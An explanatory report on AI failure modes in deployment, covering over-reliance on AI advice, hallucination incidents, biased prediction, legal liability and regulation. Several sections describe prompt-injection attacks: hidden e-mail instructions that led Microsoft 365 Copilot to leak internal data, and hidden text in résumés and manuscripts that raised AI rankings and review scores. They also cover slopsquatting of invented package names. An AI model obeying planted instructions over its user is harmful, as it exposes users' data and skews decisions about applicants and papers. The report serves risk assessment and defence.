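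Incorrect suggestions attributed to AI can mislead even experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

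A hospital can't use these figures as its own miss rate, since the researchers simulated the AI and made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Some of the mammograms may also have been hard to rate even without advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy below its baseline, so the advice itself caused some of the errors.

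Training doesn't reliably protect users from flawed AI advice. In a randomised trial reported by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version gave sound advice. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so the course may still have helped.

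People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0% and the cadets at 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment didn't measure errors of omission. Its rates are far below those in the mammogram study, which suggests over-reliance depends heavily on the task and on how the system has performed so far.

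The design of the check also affects how many errors people catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw an explanation written by a language model relied on the AI's answers more and detected fewer of its errors than people who had only the source document. According to *Trusting the Tool*, however, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps, although it loses some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

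### What checking costs

Checking medical notes drafted by software can remove most clinically significant errors, but it takes time. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from speech, cites research in which human checking cut these errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing. Whether the software saves time depends on how long the doctor would take to write the notes from scratch.

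These doctors had been present at the conversation, an advantage other reviewers may lack. Someone checking an AI summary of an unfamiliar contract has to read the contract too. Omissions are especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't in the summary.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invented entry, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the entry, and the least experienced left it in. One invented entry is not enough to estimate how often physicians catch such errors, but the result is consistent with the mammogram study. The omissions may have mattered less, because physicians who wrote notes for the same patients by hand left out the same items 58% of the time.

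An organisation can measure its own staff's miss rate by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many they miss. Without such a test, the clerk's 20% in the formula above is a guess.

### Disruption in running services

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented case of prompt injection in a widely used product. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered it in January 2025. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking e-mail with hidden instructions. Copilot would read the e-mail while working, follow the instructions and extract sensitive internal data without the employee having to click on anything.

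Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. It attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and had closed the flaw by the time it became public on June 11. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers could not install a fix and were exposed until the company finished. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft classified the flaw as critical.

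There is no public evidence that EchoLeak harmed anyone, and Microsoft said no customers were affected. In the official vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none" but potential technical impact as "total". A risk register should therefore count EchoLeak as evidence of how severe an attack could be, not as a loss that occurred.

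Hallucination has interrupted services more visibly. Apple suspended its AI news summaries in January 2025 after they produced false headlines. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) mentions the suspension in the UK and traces several other cases through news reports. ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons; it now searches current news when it looks for information. In an older case, editors at the technology news site CNET eventually corrected more than half of its AI-written stories, which took up some of the labour that automation was meant to save. CNET's parent company paused AI articles there and at other sites, although CNET was reportedly preparing to use the tool again a month after telling staff it would stop.

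Biased prediction can continue for years without interrupting operations. The health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied scored patients between 2013 and 2015, and their findings appeared in 2019. The software did not crash or produce obviously absurd scores, so a hospital that monitored only errors and downtime would have noticed no problem. Changing what the software predicted greatly reduced the racial disparity in the manufacturer's data. Facial recognition is also often criticised for racial bias. Popchanovska and colleagues record that several technology companies announced moratoria in 2020 on selling it to the police, though a halt to sales doesn't withdraw the systems that police forces already use.

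These corrections are several years old, and neither was an overnight shutdown like Apple's. The difference may be due to detection, since anyone can compare a false headline with the article, but finding a disparity takes outcome data for whole groups. Correcting a disparity is also slower, because the organisation has to retrain or replace the model and decide what to do about everyone it has already treated unfairly.

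### From planted text to false answers

The three failures can also cause one another. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) recounts how, in March 2023, the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on personal web pages could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot state false information. To a user, the result looks like an ordinary hallucination. A company that treated it as one might switch to a more accurate model and leave the planted text in place. Staff can distinguish an injection from a hallucination only if the system records the text the model received for each answer.

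### Invented packages that attackers can register

Programmers build software partly from ready-made packages, which they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Trying to install one normally fails. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish malicious software under them. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

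*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on almost 200,000 programming requests in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. In a 2024 test on the same prompts, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open-source models 21.7%. All five models invented the same 104 names. The registries block some of these, but an attacker who registered one of the others could reach users of several companies' products.

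Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1%) had been registered within roughly six months, and one of those packages is known to have contained malware. Churilov had accidentally left the list of 104 shared names public during that time, but attackers didn't visibly take advantage of it. One of the published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others. The comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

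The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Attackers have therefore used names that models recommend, though not necessarily because models recommend them. Churilov didn't measure whether any developer installed a malicious package on a model's advice. He also tested the models without search tools, which might have let them check that a package existed.

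Checking that a package exists stops working as a safeguard once somebody has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the suspicious names their detector flagged already belonged to low-quality packages that resembled well-known projects, so an existence check would have let them through. A company can avoid the problem by letting its coding agents install only packages that its staff have approved.

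### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants can hide text in a résumé by making it white or extremely small, so that software reads it but a recruiter doesn't see it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden text in about 1%. More than 90% of these insertions contained no instructions, so explicit instructions to an AI appeared in fewer than about one résumé in a thousand. Applicants mostly hid extra content such as lists of skills, which could also influence older software that counts keywords.

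Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how much hidden text in a résumé can raise an applicant's ranking. They asked two models to rank ten synthetic applicants for an IT support job and hid either a sentence of praise or a direct instruction in one résumé. In one test, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In the other, five had ten years and five had five. The table shows how far the added text moved an applicant up on average, and how often it moved them up at all.

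| Model and added text | Equal applicants: places gained | Equal applicants: share of rankings improved | Less experienced applicant in a mixed pool: places gained | The same: share of rankings improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | 4.2 | 86% | 3.0 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | 4.1 | 85% | 6.5 | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini, praise | 0.6 | 7% | 0.0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction | 2.4 | 60% | 2.6 | 46% |

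With DeepSeek, a single hidden instruction was enough to move a less experienced applicant ahead of most others. The advantage shrank as more applicants used the trick, and with DeepSeek it approached zero when about 80% of equally qualified applicants did so. If only 1% of real résumés contain hidden text, however, most employers have few applicants using the trick, which is when it works best.

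Neither study shows that anyone got a job by hiding text in a résumé. Baxi and colleagues measured rankings from two older models, not hiring decisions, and they didn't test hidden lists of skills, the most common form of hidden text in real résumés. Zhang and colleagues measured how often applicants hide text but not whether it helped them.

Hidden text could also lead to biased prediction. Zhang and colleagues found that its use varied with applicants' demographics, industry and type of job. If one group uses it more and the screening model gives higher scores to résumés that contain it, selection rates will differ between groups even if applicants' names don't affect the scores. An employer that found such a gap might look for the cause in the training data and miss the hidden text. Comparing the text software extracts from a résumé with the text visible on the page would expose it.

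### Hidden text in manuscripts

Some scientists have used the same trick on peer reviewers. Popchanovska and colleagues cite a news report of at least 17 preprints, from 14 institutions, containing hidden instructions for AI tools to write positive reviews. Such instructions could affect many reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that a detection company flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, as entirely AI-generated.

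It is less clear that the prompts work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of a prompt like those in real papers. The model still listed weaknesses, and its review would have been positive without the prompt. *Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and four prompts taken from real manuscripts. With the most effective prompt for each model, the average score out of ten rose from 7.1 to 9.9 for DeepSeek, from 7.0 to 8.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 5.7 to 7.0 for GPT-5. The simplest prompt had almost no effect on Gemini or GPT-5, so the two studies are compatible.

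Zhou and colleagues then let an AI attacker revise the prompt up to three times. Scores from Gemini and DeepSeek rose almost to ten, while GPT-5's average stayed at about seven. The attack relies on software that extracts a PDF's text, because white lettering would be invisible to a reviewer model that looked at images of the pages. The experiment tested only AI reviewers and did not include the human reviewers and editors who also influence acceptance.

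### What accident theory adds

Listing hallucination, prompt injection and bias on separate lines of a risk register implies that each is a part that might break, but in the package attack most of the parts work normally. The package registry accepts a new upload, and the installer fetches the package with the requested name. Without those two steps, the model's mistake would be a minor nuisance.

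The sociologist Charles Perrow's Normal Accident Theory concerns systems of this kind. As Popchanovska and colleagues summarise it, small failures can interact in unexpected ways when a system has many interacting parts and is tightly coupled, meaning that one step quickly triggers the next, so accidents are a normal property of the system. Assessors therefore have reason to examine the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves. For example, requiring approval before a coding agent installs anything new loosens one such connection, whether the package name was hallucinated or came from planted text.

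STAMP, an accident model developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations and operators constrain the technical process, while information about problems flows back up. Accidents happen when constraints are absent or unenforced, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late. Applying STAMP to the refund chatbot means asking who can switch it off and how quickly customers' complaints reach that person. If complaints go to a call centre that has no contact with the chatbot's operators, the company has a dangerous gap in its feedback even if every component passes its tests. Neither theory provides a probability, so both supplement the measurements in a risk assessment.

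### What organisations report doing afterwards

Popchanovska and colleagues examined how organisations, courts and regulators respond to AI failures. They collected 9,705 incident entries from three public databases, with one news article for each. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and sort 6,893 of the entries into the 32 response types in their AI Risk Response Taxonomy. In almost all of the remaining entries, the model identified no reported response.

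An investigation of the incident appeared in 30% to 43% of the classified entries, depending on the database, and a restriction on the system or its use in 20% to 25%. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 34% to 45%, and denial or avoidance in only 3% to 4%. News outlets cover public events such as lawsuits more than internal repairs, so these figures are not the shares of all responses.

The taxonomy counts announced plans alongside completed actions, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not test whether any response reduced harm or prevented a repeat. Some entries are also misclassified. The entry on the Norwegian man counts as a restriction because its article mentioned Apple's suspension of a different product. An assessor can use the taxonomy to list possible responses but not to decide which of them would work.

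Popchanovska and colleagues also traced five typical kinds of incident in detail:

- fabricated legal citations
- harmful chatbot answers to vulnerable users
- defamatory falsehoods about real people
- AI-generated publishing without proper review
- chatbots that misinform customers or the public

Most of these center on false statements, and none concerns biased prediction. Attempts to correct false statements can fail, as the legal cases show. In a California lawsuit, a judge asked the lawyers to explain errors in a brief that contained AI-generated citations. They submitted a revised version that still contained false citations.

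## Who is legally liable for the harm?

The lawyers who twice filed false citations had to answer to the judge because anyone who signs a court filing owes duties to the court. People seeking compensation for harm caused by an AI system, however, must show that a company or an individual breached a duty, because the model is not a legal person and can't be sued. What they have to prove depends on whether the harm came from hallucination, biased prediction or prompt injection.

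The evidence also varies in weight. A decided case establishes who won and why, while a settlement shows only what the parties accepted to end the dispute, and a complaint contains only one side's allegations.

### A chatbot's false promise

The best-known decision about a false statement to a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Staff later told Moffatt that the airline did not accept retroactive claims.

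Moffatt won on the theory of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to prove five things:

- The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- The defendant was careless in making it.
- The claimant reasonably relied on it.
- The claimant lost something as a result.

Reliance was the most debatable point. The law firm Lerners explains that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which Moffatt didn't read. The tribunal still found the reliance reasonable, because a customer has no reason to think one part of a company's website is more accurate than another. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) quotes the finding that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", and Moffatt didn't have to explain why the chatbot got the policy wrong.

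Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* covers the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, less than the C$880 Moffatt had claimed.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal. Air Canada also didn't submit the relevant contract terms as evidence. Another company might defend itself better with a clear disclaimer, although consumer law often limits the liability a disclaimer can exclude.

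### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts have far more experience with hallucinations in their own case files. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early and much-cited example, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty over citations invented by ChatGPT. The judge found that the two lawyers involved acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements to the court.

The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) sets out the legal basis for such penalties in unusual detail. Lawyers break the rules by signing and filing a document that cites nonexistent cases or grossly misrepresents real ones, not by using AI for research or drafting. It generally makes no difference whether the mistake came from a model or a person, so a court can find a violation by looking up the cited cases, without proving that anyone used AI.

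In *LNU*, an immigration law firm let law graduates who were not yet licensed write its briefs, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. One brief cited two cases that never existed, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The lawyers called the false citations typographical errors and replaced them with real cases with similar names that didn't support the same points. At the hearing, one lawyer repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was possible.

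The court suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months. It said the penalty was severe because they had repeatedly lacked candour, and that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if they had disclosed the use of AI and apologised. Their clients had still won the appeal, so a court may punish a false citation that did the client no harm. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals then gave one of the lawyers a matching suspension from the immigration courts, where his firm did most of its work.

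| Case | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | June 2023 | $5,000 penalty |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | December 2025 | About $110,000 in fines and fees for two lawyers; client's case dismissed permanently |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | $2,500 penalty |
| *LNU v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | June 2026 | $2,500 penalty and six-month suspension for each of two lawyers |
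| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Mississippi | June 2026 | All four lawyers, from both sides, removed from the case; two barred from the district's federal court for two years |
| Supreme Court of Ohio | November 2026 | Indefinite suspension, partly for other misconduct |

The penalties depend heavily on what the lawyers do after someone spots the error. In *Couvrette*, three briefs contained 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, the judge found that the lead lawyer tried to cover up the errors by deleting the false material and refiling his argument. In a Delaware case, three lawyers broke professional rules, but the judge fined only two, $3,000 each. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway, as Law360's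 *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

Clients can suffer too. The plaintiff in *Couvrette* lost a $12 million claim over her family's winery, though the judge thought she was partly to blame because she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. A New York federal judge also ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A client who loses a case this way might sue the lawyer for malpractice, but would have to prove that the case would otherwise have succeeded.

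Reported totals can exaggerate the role of AI in a lawyer's liability. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer who owes more than $647,000 in judgments. Only $7,500 of that total was for the four invented cases in her brief. Most of the rest came from a malpractice judgment over her handling of a dispute about a roof.

Court filings can also contain invented facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports on a filing with police testimony that ChatGPT made up. A false quotation from a trial witness may be harder to catch than a false citation, because a judge can't look it up in a legal database.

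### How common are the penalties?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely cited list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin cautions in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list doesn't cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings.

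The database includes cases that led to no sanction and cases that did not involve a lawyer. The legal data company Vaquill analysed the 1,492 US entries in October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves. Of the 587 that involved lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and only 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. The *Couvrette* total is about 37 times that median. In Canada, a lawyer's $31,150 bill for costs set a national record in June 2026, according to an expert in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

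The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem for the courts. The recent figures will probably rise somewhat, though, because he is evidently still adding older cases. His database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23, but it lists only 117 cases for the fourth quarter so far.

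Errors that are harder to notice may also be replacing invented cases. The Ninth Circuit distinguishes fabrications from "inaccuracies", in which a lawyer cites a real case for a point it doesn't support. Newer models produce fewer fabrications, but inaccuracies remain common, and a law firm that checks only whether each cited case exists would miss them.

### The Crown prosecutor's imaginary precedent

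A false citation may have no legal consequence if the decision it supported was otherwise lawful. The High Court in London reached this result in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* on October 29, 2026. A boy, now 14, challenged the decision of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to continue prosecuting him for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. The written record of the CPS's decision relied three times on a 2024 case, *R v J*.

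According to Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, both sides accepted that the case the prosecutor cited does not exist. She said she had meant a House of Lords decision from 2009, but the boy's lawyers replied that it didn't contain her propositions either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but asked only whether the principles in the record were wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. They concluded that none was, and the challenge failed.

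According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the explanation that AI produced the citation comes from the Guardian, which understood that an internet search had returned an AI summary containing the fictional case. The CPS confirmed only that the error came from legal research on the internet, and the judgment doesn't attribute the citation to AI.

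The CPS had already admitted putting hallucinated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. Two invented authorities first appeared in the grounds of opposition, and junior counsel then carried them into a second document (Legal Cheek, *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court*, 2026). The judge accepted the CPS's apology but warned that such an error could have had serious consequences in other circumstances (quoted in Legal Futures). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by late October.

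### False statements about real people

If a model's output falsely states that someone committed a crime, that person may be able to sue the developer for defamation. In US law, the claimant must generally prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault and caused harm. A private person usually has to show only negligence, but a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This test is difficult to apply when no employee wrote or read the statement.

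OpenAI won the first prominent case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in a Georgia state court in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings about inaccurate output, soon realised the accusation was false and never published it. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. It also found no negligence, no actual malice and no damages that Walters could recover.

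Developers could still lose other cases, and a claim would be stronger if readers believed the statement and acted on it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers cancelled contracts because Google's AI search summaries falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. In August 2025, Meta settled a claim by the activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, which left open whether Meta would have lost.

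Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a different route, because it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate whether or not anyone's reputation suffers. The Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer relied on this rule when he complained to his country's data protection authority.

### When a vendor's model screens job applicants

Claims over biased prediction usually concern decisions about jobs, housing or credit. Under a disparate impact theory, an applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. The US Supreme Court accepted the theory for employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the main employment discrimination statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. A claim under Title VII has three stages:

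1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it disadvantages a protected group, such as women.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

The last stage is particularly relevant to AI because a vendor can train many versions of a screening model, and some may be about equally accurate but have smaller gaps between groups. An employer that never asked the vendor to compare versions may struggle to explain why it kept one with a larger gap.

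These laws mainly bind employers, but many employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor is liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had never applied for a job at Workday, but he sued it in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its software.

Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's case against Workday to proceed in 2024 because federal discrimination law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley alleged that companies had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to Workday. If so, Workday was doing a job traditionally done by employers and could be liable as their agent. A company that supplies only a spreadsheet for sorting applications would not be liable as an agent, because it takes no part in the decision. Lin rejected a separate argument that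 Workday was an employment agency. In 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, without deciding whether discrimination had occurred.

Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026, extended the case, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws don't protect people elsewhere who apply for jobs outside the state. Lin disagreed because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. Other vendors based in California could face similar claims from around the world.

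Lin also refused to dismiss a claim that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

Workday calls the allegations false. It says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that they consider only job qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. This is a good defense against a claim of deliberate discrimination, but a weaker one against a claim of disparate impact, which can rest entirely on the effect of a neutral-looking input. Judge Lin has allowed the plaintiffs to pursue their claim, but they still have to prove that the software caused a disparity.

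### Settlements over biased decisions

In 2024, the tenant-screening company SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle a Massachusetts class action. The plaintiffs alleged that its automated scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers, partly because they relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers' value. SafeRent, like Workday, was a vendor, and landlords made the final decisions. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish that vendors are liable.

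A state can also bring a similar claim. In July 2025 the lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that its underwriting model for student loans harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. One of the model's inputs was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college.

In a smaller, often-cited case, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The EEOC alleged intentional discrimination through a fixed age rule, not a skewed prediction, so the settlement is a poor basis for estimating the cost of disparate impact.

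The federal government has since turned against disparate impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department went further with an opinion against the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. But an executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue under it, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley* are doing. States can also enforce their own laws. A US employer is therefore less likely than in 2023 to face a federal investigation, but not necessarily less likely to face a lawsuit.

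### Who pays for a planted instruction?

Hardly any published court decisions address liability for prompt injection. One reason may be that few victims can show a loss. For example, Microsoft said that EchoLeak affected no customers, so a customer would have had little to claim for. Victims may also not know that an injection caused their loss, and commercial contracts often require private arbitration of disputes. Courts will probably start with the law on ordinary data breaches, which doesn't depend on whether the attacker exploited a database or a language model.

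The GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. After a breach, they generally have 72 hours to notify the regulator and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In the United States, every state requires notice of certain breaches, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat poor security as an unfair business practice. If the refund chatbot reveals customer records to an attacker, the company may have to report the breach even though its software worked as designed and nobody stole a password.

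In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a close parallel to prompt injection, a case in which hackers had published data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate. The involvement of criminals doesn't automatically excuse the organisation, and a person's fear of future misuse can count as damage. A company that suffers a prompt injection would therefore need records of the risks it identified and the controls it chose.

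Outside data protection law, a victim can claim for breach of contract or negligence. A contract claim is simpler if the company promised a particular level of security. For negligence, the victim must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the loss it would prevent, which is the probability of harm, P, multiplied by its size, L:

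B < P × L

In a hypothetical case, having a person approve an AI assistant's payments costs $20,000 a year and prevents 80% of attacks. If an attacker has a 5% chance a year of stealing $1 million, approval saves an expected $40,000 a year, so omitting it looks negligent. If the chance is 1%, the expected saving is only $8,000, less than approval costs. Courts rarely calculate negligence this precisely, but the likelihood of an attack could become a central dispute between expert witnesses. Public warnings, such as the NCSC's statement that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, make it hard for a company to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack.

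### Dividing fault between attacker, developer and deployer

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI assistant to pay its clients' bills, and a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice that make the assistant send away $100,000 of a client's money.

The fraudster has committed a crime and is liable for the full loss, but the client may never find out who it was. The bookkeeping firm, as the deployer, is the most obvious defendant because it decided that the assistant could make large payments without approval and it has a contract with the client. The developer built a model that followed the planted text, but the client has no contract with the developer and would have to show that the model was defective or the developer careless. That will be difficult if every competing model has a similar weakness and the developer warned its customers about it, but easier if the developer advertised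 the assistant as safe for unsupervised payments.

A court might assign 50% of the fault for the client's $100,000 loss to the fraudster, 40% to the bookkeeping firm and 10% to the developer. In some US states each defendant pays only its own share, so the client would recover $50,000 from the two companies and lose the fraudster's half. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole $100,000 from either company, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. The firm might also have a contractual claim against the developer, but software contracts commonly cap liability at a year's fees. If the firm pays $12,000 a year for the assistant, it would bear most of its share itself.

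Deployers are the usual defendants for hallucination too, as in *Moffatt*, because they make the statement to the customer. The exception is defamation by a developer's own chatbot, where the developer is the defendant. For biased prediction, *Mobley* could shift more liability to vendors. The common question is who controlled the decision or could have prevented the harm. An assessor can record the answer for each entry in the risk register, along with any contractual cap on liability.

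A new EU Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove negligence, and the manufacturer's liability isn't reduced if a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the harm. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so neither Moffatt nor the bookkeeping firm's client could have used it.

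### What regulators require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness. An amendment has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

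Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risk throughout the system's life once the duties begin. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them and test whether the measures work. Related articles require them to check training data for bias and to achieve suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity, including resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. These rules can cover hallucination, prompt injection and biased prediction, but only in high-risk uses.

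Some deployers will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI only for hiring generally doesn't have to carry out this assessment.

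The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models are already in force. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Its developer must then test the model (including against attacks), reduce systemic risks and keep the model secure. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the Act defines systemic risk too narrowly by tying it to the most advanced models. A smaller model could spread false statements or discriminate on a large scale if enough institutions relied on it. They think the EU's Digital Services Act handles this better, because its systemic-risk rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and explicitly cover harm to fundamental rights.

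Colorado has also scaled back its AI law. The 2024 version would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The legislature delayed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law's main requirements are to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. Until then, Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with AI.

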